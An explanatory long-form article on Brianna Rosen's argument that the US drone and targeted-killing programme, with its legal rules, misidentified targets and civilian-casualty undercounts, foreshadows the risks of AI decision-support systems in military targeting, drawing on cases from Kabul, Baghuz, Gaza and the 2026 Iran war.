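# Brianna Rosen on lessons from the US drone and targeted killing program for military AI

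## The US drone campaign and Rosen's route from it to AI

Brianna Rosen is a former White House official who works on technology and war at the University of Oxford and at Just Security, a law and policy forum at New York University School of Law. She argues that the US drone campaign after the September 11, 2001 attacks shows how military artificial intelligence is likely to go wrong. In her account, the drones that officials promoted as precise weapons made force easier to use, the government counted its errors badly, and secrecy kept officials and the public from correcting them.

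Drones are aircraft that crews fly from the ground, often from another continent. They can watch a house or a road for hours and then fire a missile at it, with almost no risk to the crew. The United States used them against Al Qaeda, its affiliates and later the Islamic State (ISIS) in Afghanistan and Iraq, where American troops were fighting, and in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, far from those battlefields. The government uses the term "direct action" for these strikes and for special operations raids against terrorism suspects.

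### Targets and legal authority

Much of the campaign consisted of targeted killing, in which a state deliberately kills a chosen person who is not in its custody. Rosen's 2022 doctoral thesis, *The Morality of Force in Asymmetric Warfare*, describes how the Bush administration drew up a secret list of "high value" targets, beginning with Al Qaeda's military commander, Mohammed Atef. Analysts might watch for weeks or months before a planned strike. In a signature strike, officials don't know the names of the people they target, but choose them because their behaviour fits a pattern associated with militants, such as travelling a certain route in certain company. The military also carries out "dynamic" strikes, with minimal planning, against what it takes to be an imminent threat to its own forces or their allies. "Dynamic" refers to the haste, and the target may or may not be a known person.

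The campaign's main basis in American law is the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force, which Congress passed within days of the September 11 attacks. It let the president use force against those he determined to have "planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the attacks. Successive administrations stretched it to cover "associated forces". In 2014 the Obama administration applied it to ISIS, which was by then an enemy of Al Qaeda, and later to Al Shabaab in Somalia. Rosen writes that by 2022 presidents had relied on it in at least twenty countries, and that the full list of groups the United States considered itself at war with was classified.

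A separate legal difficulty is deciding whether a strike takes place within an armed conflict. In an armed conflict, international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war and includes the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, lets a state kill enemy fighters because of the force they belong to. Outside armed conflict, a state may not kill people on that ground. The Bush administration claimed to be in one armed conflict with transnational terrorist groups wherever they operated, and its successors kept the claim. The philosophers Michael Walzer and Jeff McMahan, who agree on little else about the ethics of war, have both called counterterrorism mostly police work. Rosen thinks this conclusion is too hasty. She argues that a strike on ISIS members fighting Kurdish forces looks like war, as does one on a weapons depot five miles away, but that a strike on a private house thirty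 miles away is harder to classify, and there is no clear distance at which the rules should change.

Both the military and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) carried out strikes. Military strikes were subject to the Defense Department's reporting requirements, and its personnel were trained in the laws of war. The CIA's strikes were covert operations, which the government does not publicly acknowledge. Obama said he intended to move most of the covert strikes to the Pentagon, where they would be more visible. A reporting rule that applies only to the Pentagon leaves people killed in CIA strikes out of the count.

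Estimates of the number of strikes vary with who counted and where. Rosen uses figures from outside monitors, which show about fifty strikes in Pakistan and Yemen during Bush's two terms, most of them in 2008, after surveillance and precision weapons had improved. They show about 550 in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen under Obama, or one every 5.4 days. In her first article on drone policy, Just Security's *To End the Forever Wars, Rein in the Drones*, she gives a rate of one every four days for Trump's first term, or about 365 strikes over four years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reevaluating U.S. Military Use of Drone Technology* reports that Trump launched more strikes in his first two years than Obama did in eight. It counts 542 under Obama, so Trump's rate would have been at least one every day and a half. The two claims about Trump cannot both be true of the same set of strikes.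 Presumably the higher count includes battlefields that the lower one leaves out.

The jump in strikes from Bush to Obama is better supported, and it is consistent with Rosen's claim that drones lower the threshold for using force. But strikes also fell steeply in Obama's second term, when the same aircraft were available, so a government with drones can still choose to carry out fewer strikes. This fits with what Rosen wrote in 2021, that the problem lies with how drones make it easier to resort to force and "not with drone technology per se".

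### The rules from 2013 to the second Trump administration

CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* describes a leaked classified study of how strikes were approved in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, before any public standard existed. Seven decision makers, including the president, had to approve each operation unanimously. Two independent forms of intelligence had to confirm that the target belonged to an approved terrorist organisation, and no intelligence could contradict them.

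In May 2013 Obama issued the Presidential Policy Guidance, his rules for direct action outside "areas of active hostilities", a US policy label with no meaning in international law. To decide where the label applied, officials weighed the size of the terrorist threat, the intensity of American operations and the need to protect American forces. Inside such areas only the laws of war applied. Elsewhere, a target had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat to U.S. persons", as Just Security's *Biden's Drone Policy Review* (2021) recounts, and capture had to be infeasible. Officials also needed "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed, a far stricter test than the laws of war impose. Agencies across the government reviewed each proposal, which drew complaints about bottlenecks and about reviewers with little operational experience.

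Executive Order 13732 followed in 2016. It required the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, to publish a yearly summary of strikes outside active battlefields, with an assessment of how many civilians they had killed. The order covered every agency, including the CIA.

In his first year, Trump replaced the 2013 guidance with a document called Principles, Standards, and Procedures, which became public only in 2021. It kept much of the older structure but gave commanders more room, requiring only "reasonable certainty" that the target was present. The near-certainty test for civilians formally remained, but according to press reports that Rosen cites, it was applied only to women and children, with the lower standard for adult men. In 2019 Trump revoked the part of the 2016 order that required figures from all agencies to be published, which left only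 the Pentagon's. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he argued that the requirement was superfluous and distracting. In January 2020 he ordered the drone strike in Iraq that killed Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general, extending the practice from armed groups to officials of another state.

On his first day in office, in January 2021, Biden put temporary limits on strikes outside Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq and ordered a review. The review had not yet produced new rules when the military resumed strikes in Somalia that July, citing the defence of partner forces, or when the Kabul strike killed ten civilians that August. Biden signed the new rules, the Presidential Policy Memorandum, in October 2022. Accounts differ on how far they departed from the Trump rules. According to early reports, the White House was combining the Obama and Trump rules, but a senior defence official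 later told CBS News that Biden's policies were carbon copies of those from Obama's second term.

The second Trump administration discarded these restrictions within weeks. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the leaders of US Africa Command in Germany and signed a directive that gave commanders more latitude over whom to strike and loosened White House control. Under Biden, planned strikes had typically targeted senior leaders of terrorist groups; the new policy widened the range of people who could be targeted. Officials at the meeting discussed Al Shabaab and the Houthis in Yemen as possible targets. It was unclear whether other regional commands received the same directive. The Pentagon issued no formal statement, and its press office referred a reporter to a social media post in which Hegseth had replied "Correct" to a CBS story about the change, according to Air Force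 Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025).

The administration's main justification is speed. National Security Council spokesman Brian Hughes told the Washington Examiner (*Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes*, 2025) that "Biden-era bureaucracy" had been preventing American forces from doing their job. Sebastian Gorka, the White House's senior director for counterterrorism, told The Free Press that military and CIA strikes no longer needed approval from the president or the national security adviser and could now be approved lower in the chain of command. The defence official who spoke to CBS said a faster process and a lower threshold might weaken terrorist groups sooner, but at a higher risk of bad decisions and civilian deaths.

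In September 2025 the administration carried out a lethal strike in the Caribbean on a boat it accused of smuggling drugs, going beyond earlier presidents' counterterrorism practice. An article in Just Security's *War on Terror* collection called the strike a "dangerous departure" even from the precedents of the previous two decades, on the grounds that it lacked any credible legal basis.

### Rosen's career and writing

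Rosen spent about ten years as a US civil servant, including posts at the National Security Council under Obama and in the Office of the Vice President. She now directs a programme on cyber and technology policy at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government and is an executive editor at Just Security. The school describes her government work only as advice on national security, technology and foreign policy.

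Rosen herself has disclosed little more than that. In the preface to her thesis, she writes that she entered the White House confident that Obama would take a moral approach to national security, and left "less sanguine" because the next president would inherit a targeted killing apparatus with global reach and almost no limit on its use. In Carnegie Council's *When the War Machine Decides* (2024), a podcast interview, she lists the bodies that feed into drone operations: several intelligence agencies, the Defense and State Departments, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the White House. Neither account describes a particular decision or gives her any role in approving strikes. The thesis also describes Obama in January 2010 looking over photographs of suspects in Yemen, some of them teenage girls, and asking how old they are. Her footnotes credit this exchange to the *New York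 Times*, though a quick reader could mistake it for her own recollection. Her case about the drone programme rests on published documents and journalism, which anyone can check, and it should be judged on those.

Her doctorate is in public policy, but most of the thesis is moral philosophy. It concerns asymmetric warfare, meaning conflict between sides with very unequal military power or with unconventional tactics. She argues against what she calls traditionalism, a view she associates with Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), which holds that war has its own moral rules and that soldiers may kill each other whichever side is in the right. She argues that traditionalists cannot explain why this equality should hold between the soldiers of any two states but not when a state fights an armed group. The last of the thesis's four papers applies the rival view, revisionism, to American direct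 action. Here she follows McMahan in holding that a person loses the right not to be killed only by being morally responsible for an unjust threat. Neither belonging to a group nor driving down a particular road establishes that responsibility. Under this standard, whether a killing is permissible depends heavily on who the target is and what that person has done, which helps explain why so much of her later work is about misidentification.

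In her thesis, Rosen writes that "there is nothing inherently problematic about drone technology" and blames how governments have used it. But she also rejects the philosopher Bradley Strawser's argument that policymakers are morally obliged to use drones where they are more precise than the alternatives. She thinks he overstates their precision and leaves out the moral drawbacks of using them.

She began publishing on drones while she was still writing the thesis. In the February 2021 article, a month into Biden's term, she warned that bringing troops home could increase the reliance on drones. According to the publication list of the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict (ELAC), she turned to civilian harm in November 2021, first with a co-written set of questions about the Baghuz strikes in Syria and then with "Tragic Mistakes: Breaking the Military Culture of Impunity".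 In the title of a May 2023 piece, she asked whether the Pentagon always knows whom it is killing.

Rosen has also worked on how the war on terror might end. In September 2023 she ran a series of articles on the subject, and Just Security's *Introduction to Symposium Ending Perpetual War* (2023) opened with the claim that the war had "at least largely been won". In her thesis a year earlier, she had found "no victory in sight". Both texts argue for an end to the fighting, but from quite different premises. The series grew into a twenty-chapter book that she edited, *Perpetual War and International Law* (2026). Just Security announced the book in September 2025 for the anniversary of the 9/11 attacks, when it was available only for pre-order. Booksellers gave the publication date as April 23, 2026, so lists of her work disagree about the year. The contributors trace how legal arguments from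 the war on terror came to legitimise military action and eroded the boundary between war and peace. They include Harold Koh, who as the State Department's legal adviser had defended a broad reading of when a threat counts as "imminent". Just Security's *Book Release* (2025) lists Rosen as both editor and contributor, but summarises the book's overall themes without describing her chapter.

Rosen first brought artificial intelligence into her work on drones in October 2023, with *AI and the Future of Drone Warfare*, published by Just Security. She wrote it in response to Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. Much of the public debate then concerned lethal autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Rosen expected the larger and less visible change to come from software that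 would go through intelligence and drone footage and "compile target lists for human approval". Such software is an AI decision-support system, which analyses intelligence and recommends targets or courses of action to a human who decides.

The war in Gaza began days after that article and gave her a case to write about. She published "Unhuman Killings: AI and Civilian Harm in Gaza" in December 2023, and in March 2024 she told the Carnegie Council that her research on military AI had "organically grown" out of her work on drones. She then published proposals for governing the technology, including *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust* (2024). In April 2026 she wrote a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, specifically on decision-support systems, which its title calls "A Neglected Source of Military AI Risk". Most of her other publications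 that spring were about cyberattacks and AI agents.

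## How civilians were misidentified and left out of the count

Most civilian casualties of US military action between 2007 and 2012 occurred because forces attacked people they had mistaken for legitimate targets. Larry Lewis, a scientist who has worked on every official US study of civilian harm, reported this in 2013, according to Human Rights Watch. An accurate missile does not prevent this kind of error. Rosen made this point in Just Security in February 2021, writing that drone strikes are only as precise as the intelligence behind them.

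That November, in Just Security's *Tragic Mistakes*, she traced the error to the definition of a combatant. If the definition is too broad, a crew can follow every rule and still kill a civilian. The officers who later count the dead use the same definition, so they may record the civilian as a fighter.

### Who counts as a fighter

In war, forces may attack enemy fighters but not civilians, unless a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting. Armed groups seldom wear uniforms or publish lists of members, so someone has to decide who belongs. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the laws of war, uses a narrow test under which a person can be targeted as a member only while their continuous function is to fight. Someone who only raises money for the group remains a civilian.

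The US military asks whether a person is "formally or functionally" part of an armed group. As evidence, it accepts that the person used the group's safe houses, travelled its secret routes, or accompanied its members in remote areas, though a relative or a hired driver might do all of these things. Anyone who meets the test can be targeted at any time, even if their work for the group isn't military.

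The United States and the ICRC also disagree about civilians who join in the fighting. The American definition of direct participation includes acts that substantially help an enemy sustain combat operations. The ICRC holds that civilians regain their protection when they stop taking part. The United States rejects this as a "revolving door" that would protect a man from attack every morning after he laid bombs at night, and it restores protection only to those who have stopped permanently.

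The first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States never ratified, requires forces to treat a person as a civilian when they are unsure. When Rosen wrote, the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* contained no such presumption. Officers had to take "feasible precautions" and interpret the available information in good faith, but they did not have to hold fire because they doubted who someone was, even when they had time to wait. The Pentagon revised the manual in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. This change largely answers her objection about doubt, but it does not by itself narrow the criteria for membership.

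The American position has a respectable legal defence. Rosen concedes that there is no settled standard for membership of an armed group, and a state is not bound by a treaty it has not joined. Military lawyers add that the law judges a commander on what he knew at the time. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, maintains in its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2025 that its forces routinely follow policies stricter than the law requires. These arguments mostly concern whether a strike was lawful, whereas Rosen objects that the rules allow too many wrongful deaths to pass as lawful.

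### Signature strikes

The same problem is worse in signature strikes, which target unidentified people based on their behaviour. *Managing the Terrorism Threat with Drones* (2023) describes them as largely a past practice.

Ordinary people do many of the things that militants do. In a hypothetical district of 10,000 men, 100 are fighters, and a profile of militant behaviour correctly flags 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag 90 fighters and 495 civilians, so only about 15 percent of the flagged men would be fighters. Analysts can improve on this by combining several independent signs, but they also need to know how often civilians show those signs.

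A signature strike is also hard to check afterwards, because investigators have no named target to compare with the dead man, and the behaviour that prompted the attack may be the only evidence that he was a militant. In January 2015 a drone strike in Pakistan on what officials took to be Al Qaeda compounds killed two Western hostages, the American aid worker Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. Truthout's *Re-examining Drone Strikes in the Wake of Hostage Killings* cites the case as evidence that the US government largely did not know whom it was killing, though one strike cannot establish that. Both hostages had governments looking for them, whereas a local labourer killed in the same compound might easily have remained recorded as a militant.

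In Just Security's *Death by Drones* (May 2023), Rosen asks whether the Pentagon infers membership of Al Qaeda from proximity to known terrorist locations or from "other signatures associated with terrorist activity". This comes close to the criticism other writers make of "signature strikes", a term she does not use there or in *Tragic Mistakes*. She later raised a similar worry about AI-generated targets in Gaza in Just Security's *Unhuman Killings*.

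### Kabul, August 2021

On August 26, 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber from the local branch of ISIS killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. The military then received more than 60 intelligence reports of further attacks, which repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. Roughly 90 percent of the cars registered in Afghanistan in 2015 were Corollas, according to *The military keeps finding it did nothing wrong when it investigates itself* (Schogol, 2021).

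General Kenneth McKenzie, who led U.S. Central Command, described the events of August 29 at a press briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). As many as six MQ-9 Reaper drones were watching a compound that intelligence had linked to ISIS. At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla pulled up, and two men got out and collected a bag. The crews followed the car for eight hours. It stopped at the office of an American aid group, where men unloaded bags and jugs. At about that time, a report came in that an ISIS cell leader was dropping off supplies. In the afternoon men loaded the car with items that analysts took for explosives. At 4:51 p.m. it backed into a courtyard three kilometres from the airport. A man walked up to it, and the analysts judged him to be a co-conspirator. Two minutes later a Hellfire missile hit the car.

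The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker, and the "explosives" were water containers. The man in the courtyard was apparently his cousin, who had opened the gate. Rosen thinks the operators considered the cousin a combatant simply because he was with Ahmadi. The missile killed three men and seven children. The strike team had seen two adults and no children, but analysts who later reviewed the footage found partly hidden figures moving in the compound. The CIA was also watching and saw children nearby, but its warning did not reach the drone operators in time, according to Human Rights Watch.

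The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), he blamed execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. He found that the team had genuinely believed in the threat and had broken no law. Intentionally killing a civilian is a war crime, and *Mistakes in War* (2024), a law article that discusses both Kabul and Baghuz, examines whether killing one by mistake can also be a crime. The team's honest belief may clear them, but it doesn't explain why their procedures failed to catch the error.

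McKenzie stressed that the strike was not rushed, since the team had watched the car for eight hours, but he also told reporters that the urgency of the threat had left no time to study the target's "pattern of life". More time might have helped, but in the eight hours they had, the analysts mostly saw more innocent behaviour and misread it. The original lead had some basis, since rockets hit the airport the next day from the compound where the surveillance had begun. The team's mistake was tying Ahmadi to the plot. It did not know who he was, and chose his car because he had visited a suspect address and then behaved as a bomber might. This is very close to the reasoning behind a signature strike, although the military classed the attack as self-defence.

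Central Command acknowledged possible civilian casualties within about six hours of the strike, and documents described in the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* confirm how early it knew of them. Three days later, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, still called the strike "righteous". The military admitted its mistake on September 17, after the *New York Times* published an investigation.

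### Baghuz, March 2019

Baghuz was the last territory ISIS held in Syria, and tens of thousands of women and children were there among the fighters. On March 18, 2019, ISIS counterattacked the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), the Kurdish-led partners of the United States. The SDF called for air support and said there were no civilians in the area. An American special forces officer was relying on a drone with a standard-definition camera. A second drone's high-definition camera showed women and children, but the officer did not know that drone was there, according to the *New York Times* reporting that Schogol summarises. A crewed F-15E fighter jet dropped three 500-pound bombs.

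The unit that had ordered the strike made the only immediate assessment and judged the strike lawful. A later military investigation found at least four civilians dead and eight wounded. Central Command told the *Times* in 2021 that it could not determine whether another 60 people were combatants, because several women and at least one child had been carrying weapons. Rosen objects that carrying a weapon does not make someone a member of an armed group, particularly in a dangerous place where people arm themselves for protection.

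The 60 made up 75 percent of the roughly 80 people hit. Civilians were 5 percent of those hit if the four acknowledged civilian deaths were the only ones, and 80 percent if all 60 were civilians too, for a total of 64. The official findings were compatible with either figure.

Rosen argues that if the military still could not tell years after the strike who was a civilian, it could not have judged beforehand whether civilian deaths would be excessive. This overstates the point a little, since the officer expected no civilian deaths. Her criticism of the precautions is stronger. The investigation recommended high-definition video for similar strikes in future, and she asks why the military had not already required it.

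In November 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a new review under General Michael Garrett. In the U.S. Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022), Garrett concluded that the commander had acted reasonably on data that proved inaccurate, and that nobody had broken the law of war or tried to conceal the deaths. He counted 52 enemy fighters and four civilians killed, and 15 civilians wounded, according to PBS's *Pentagon press secretary John Kirby holds news briefing*. By that count, civilians were about 7 percent of the dead. The earlier category of 60 people whose status was undetermined was gone, and the total number of dead had fallen from about 80 to 56. The published summary doesn't explain either change. Part of the difference may come from how much of the attack each count covered, since Common Dreams (2022) links the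 56 deaths to a single bomb.

All the civilians in the new count were women or children. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon investigation of 2019 Syrian strike concludes with no disciplinary action*, 51 of the 52 dead fighters were adult men and the other was a child. Human Rights Watch, in *US: Flawed Military Review of Civilian Casualties in Syria* (2022), and the Center for Civilians in Conflict, in *CIVIC Asks Pentagon to Release Full Findings of Probe* (2022), objected that investigators had apparently treated every adult man as a combatant. But all the men near the bombs may have been fighters, since ISIS was attacking at the time. The evidence that could settle the question is in the full review, which is classified.

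Even the four deaths that Central Command accepted were missing from the Pentagon's reports to Congress for 2019 and 2020. Garrett wrote in May 2022 that they were left out because officers had still not formally closed the case, and an incident had to be closed before it went into the reports. His explanation weakens the suspicion of a cover-up and supports Rosen's view that the failures were institutional and did not depend on anyone's bad faith.

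### Outside the White House rules

Neither strike went through the White House's process for approving drone targets. A piloted jet carried out the Baghuz strike under rules that let commanders defend partner forces. The Kabul strike used a drone, but the commanders acted under self-defence rules and needed only "reasonable certainty" about the threat. McKenzie told reporters not to draw conclusions from it about planned strikes, which would follow different rules and probably a higher standard.

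*Death by Drones* is about a strike closer to the familiar kind of targeted killing. On May 3, 2023, a drone strike in northwest Syria killed Lotfi Hassan Misto, a 56-year-old farmer whom the Pentagon at first announced as a senior Al Qaeda figure. One official later told the *Washington Post* that the military was no longer confident it had killed a senior member, while another believed that Misto belonged to Al Qaeda but was not the intended target. Rosen pointed out that a rival group controlled the area and that Al Qaeda had not announced a death, as it usually does. Task & Purpose, the outlet that published Schogol's article, later reported that an investigation had found the victim to be a civilian. Rosen noted in Just Security that October that the White House rules did not cover Syria, so this strike, too, fell outside them.

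Her evidence on misidentification therefore concerns US air strikes more broadly, and is little help in judging how well the White House process worked where it applied. It does show how much lay outside that process. Rosen writes that the military has labelled the vast majority of "these strikes" self-defence, sometimes without a clear imminent threat, and has used the label to get around stricter policies. She gives no figures for this, but the *Times* found signs of the same practice in the task force that ordered the Baghuz strike.

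### The official and independent totals

The main official evidence on strikes that the White House rules did cover is a set of totals that the Director of National Intelligence published in July 2016. The totals were for 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities between January 2009 and the end of 2015. The government estimated that these strikes killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 civilians, which makes civilians between 2 and 5 percent of the dead. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom that tracked the strikes, counted between 380 and 801 civilian deaths over the same period, so its lowest estimate is more than three times the government's highest.

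Some of the gap comes from how the government defined civilians. It left out anyone it considered part of an enemy group or a direct participant in hostilities, so its broad criteria for membership would have lowered the civilian count. It denied press reports that it treated every man of military age near a target as a combatant. The two sides also had different evidence, since officials could use intercepts and drone footage, while the Bureau relied mainly on news reports, local sources and its own fieldwork. The Department of War argues in the annual report for 2025 that outside information can be incomplete or wrong when taken alone. But the military itself routinely fails to interview survivors and witnesses, according to Inkstick's *The Failures of the Baghuz Strike Investigation*.

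Neither total establishes how many civilians died. The government did not break its figures down by strike or country, so outsiders could not compare them with the deaths reporters had recorded. The Bureau could not see the intelligence on the people killed, so it might have counted a fighter as a civilian because his neighbours called him one. Independent counts are good evidence that the official count missed people, but much weaker evidence of how many civilians died.

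The military's handling of individual claims is another reason to distrust low official figures. According to a podcast from CAFE, the *Times* examined about 1,300 Pentagon assessments of alleged civilian casualties, and the military had rejected about 1,100 of the claims as not credible. It often did so on the grounds that no American strike had taken place in the area, but its strike logs were not always complete or accurate, so a rejected claim could still have been true.

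Outside information sometimes changes the official record. In 2025, after civil society groups sent it new information, US Africa Command reopened its review of an April 2018 air strike in Somalia and added a teenage boy to the woman and child it had already acknowledged. In its report for 2025, the Department of War counted 153 civilian deaths from US operations that year, all from three strikes on Yemen, and was still assessing another 15 incidents there. It counted none from US Southern Command's operations, which include the attacks on suspected drug boats. To explain this, it referred readers to the definitions of "civilian" and "combatant" in the *Law of War Manual*.

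## What Rosen says carries over from drones to AI, and what may not

Rosen compares drones and AI most fully in her March 2024 interview with the Carnegie Council. She argues that drones made force easier to use and so more widespread, and that AI is now increasing its pace and scale. She also says that neither technology can be more precise than the intelligence behind it, and that the public debated the wrong question about drones and is doing so again with AI. She expects people to question a target less when a machine has produced it.

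The histories of the drone programme and military AI also overlap. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trains software to pick out people and vehicles in video, reached Somalia in December 2017, more than a decade into the American campaign there. Its developers first trained the software on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia.

### The cost and pace of force

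In Just Security in 2021, Rosen gave rates of one strike every 5.4 days under Obama and one every four days under Trump, or about 68 and 91 a year. The Federation of American Scientists' count matches her rate for Obama but implies a much higher one for Trump. Both sources show an increase, but Trump also loosened the rules in 2017, so drones alone can't explain the increase.

A drone keeps its crew out of danger, which makes it easier for a president to use force at all. An AI decision-support system instead reduces the labour of finding targets, which mostly helps a military already at war hit more of them. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how an American army corps used one such system, the Maven Smart System, to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Because AI and drones affect the use of force differently, Rosen needs separate evidence for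 the AI half of her claim, and she takes it mainly from the first months of the war in Gaza.

Before it had AI, Israel produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza. In its May 2021 war there, AI software produced 100 a day, and the military attacked half of them. Rosen quotes these figures from Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military at the time, in "Unhuman Killings", her December 2023 article for Just Security. (In the interview she mistakenly says that AI also produced the 50.) Kochavi was comparing a year with a war that lasted eleven days, but at 100 targets a day, a war of that length would still produce as many targets as Israel had previously produced in 22 years.

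After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, Israel struck roughly 25,000 targets in just over two months, or about 400 a day. Its military confirmed it was using an AI system called Gospel to "produce targets at a fast pace". It did not say how many of the 25,000 came from Gospel, and some presumably came from older target lists or troops calling for support.

A large military with fifty reviewers on eight-hour shifts could spend an hour on each of 400 targets a day, while a single team working around the clock would have 3.6 minutes for each. But Israel could not have watched its targets for as long as American crews watched some of theirs. The drones over Kabul followed one car for eight hours, and the crews still got it wrong. Doing that for 400 targets would take 3,200 hours of surveillance a day, or about 133 aircraft in the air at all times.

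Rosen asked how long Israeli reviewers spent on each target, and the public still has no reliable figure. Tal Mimran, a lecturer who had worked on targeting for the Israeli government, told NPR that producing targets faster left reviewers less room for judgement. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) says a military cannot legally excuse poor precautions by citing a shortage of time it created.

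Israeli officials answer that AI improves their estimates of civilian harm and reduces targeting errors. The best-known reporting on the subject, published in April 2024 by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, described Lavender, software that gives every Gazan a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. The Israeli military said the magazine had exaggerated the role of such tools, according to Responsible Statecraft.

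Early reports also suggested that operators had only seconds to decide on each person Lavender flagged. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite a later *Washington Post* investigation and consider this probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the commanders' permissive standard was more at fault than soldiers rubber-stamping a machine's output. Rosen makes a similar complaint about the American criteria for membership of an armed group. Scoring people on patterns in their data also resembles the way targets are selected for signature strikes, but applied to a whole population.

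Rosen concedes that outsiders don't know how many of the deaths in Gaza AI contributed to. Her article also attributes deaths to Hamas fighting from among civilians, Israel accepting more risk to civilians than in earlier wars, and Israel's use of larger bombs. American intelligence agencies assessed that nearly half the munitions Israel had dropped were unguided, and such bombs can miss even a carefully chosen target.

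Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, makes a version of the argument that does not depend on error. The laws of war permit attacks on enemy fighters and military objects but do not require them. Armies leave many lawful targets alone, partly because they lack the staff to find them all. AI removes that limit, so destruction can grow enormously without any unlawful strikes. He admits that this is theory. In an urban war between bitter enemies, an army without AI might still bomb as widely as its staff could manage, and nobody has measured the difference AI makes.

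The same uncertainty applies to the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. That is nearly twice the number of drone strikes in Obama's eight years in office. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Former officials told O'Connor that the software largely worked as intended and that the people using it may have been unable to keep up.

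Reporters have established less about what the software did. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) said a few weeks into the war that it was unclear how, and how extensively, the military was using these tools. Air Force Times reported that Maven used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest.

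### Precision and the data behind it

Rosen says the drone debate rested on the flawed inference that more precise weapons would mean fewer wrongful deaths, and that people are now repeating this inference about AI. Her best technical evidence comes from a 2021 report by JINSA, an American think tank. Israel trained its algorithms on billions of pieces of intelligence about how militants behave, but it had no matching data on people and places that analysts had examined and then cleared, because nobody had kept those records. A system trained this way has many examples of targets but few of civilians who resemble them, so it will tend to flag too many civilians.

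An American raid in 2019 may show how a correct detection can still lead to the wrong people being killed. As special forces attacked the Syrian compound of the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. Shabibi takes this account of Maven's role from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Two men died, and the survivor lost an arm. He said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press, but the military rejected his claim. If he is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle and the commander mistook it for a threat.

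Shabibi's analysis of strikes in Somalia found no evidence that Maven reduced harm to civilians there, and according to the headline, that harm increased. This doesn't establish that AI caused the increase, because Maven arrived in the same year that Trump relaxed the strike rules, and the military has not disclosed which strikes used Maven.

Figures published in 2024 also suggest that the software was worse than people at basic object recognition. Maven was correct about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. Because the field changes quickly, these two-year-old figures may no longer describe the system that the military used in Iran.

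On the first day of that war, at least one American missile hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) puts the toll at over 150 civilians, most of them children. Sources told CNN that Central Command had used Defense Intelligence Agency information so old that it did not show the school. In a letter to Hegseth, Kaine wrote that the building was on preselected lists of "verified" targets, and that an analyst had reportedly questioned the assessment as early as 2019.

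Many people at first blamed AI for the deadly strike on a school in Iran. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans instead. Investigators examined whether AI or other software had contributed, but more than 120 days later the Pentagon had still not released their findings, according to the Associated Press (2026).

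Whatever they conclude, Minab supports Rosen's point that a precise weapon will hit whatever is at the coordinates. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the bad entry was apparently years old and human reviewers had plenty of time to catch it. Software could also do the tedious work of comparing old entries with recent satellite images for thousands of sites, if commanders asked for it. But in a fast campaign, many old entries need checking on the same day, when reviewers have the least time to look at each.

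### Autonomous weapons and the "wrong question"

During the drone campaign, much of the ethical debate was about "riskless" war, and whether it is right to kill someone without endangering one's own forces. Rosen thinks this distracted people from how drones were expanding the use of force to more places and prolonging it. She is a little unfair to that debate. Drones made force easier to use because they removed the risk to crews, so people who worried about riskless war were worrying about the cause of the problem she describes.

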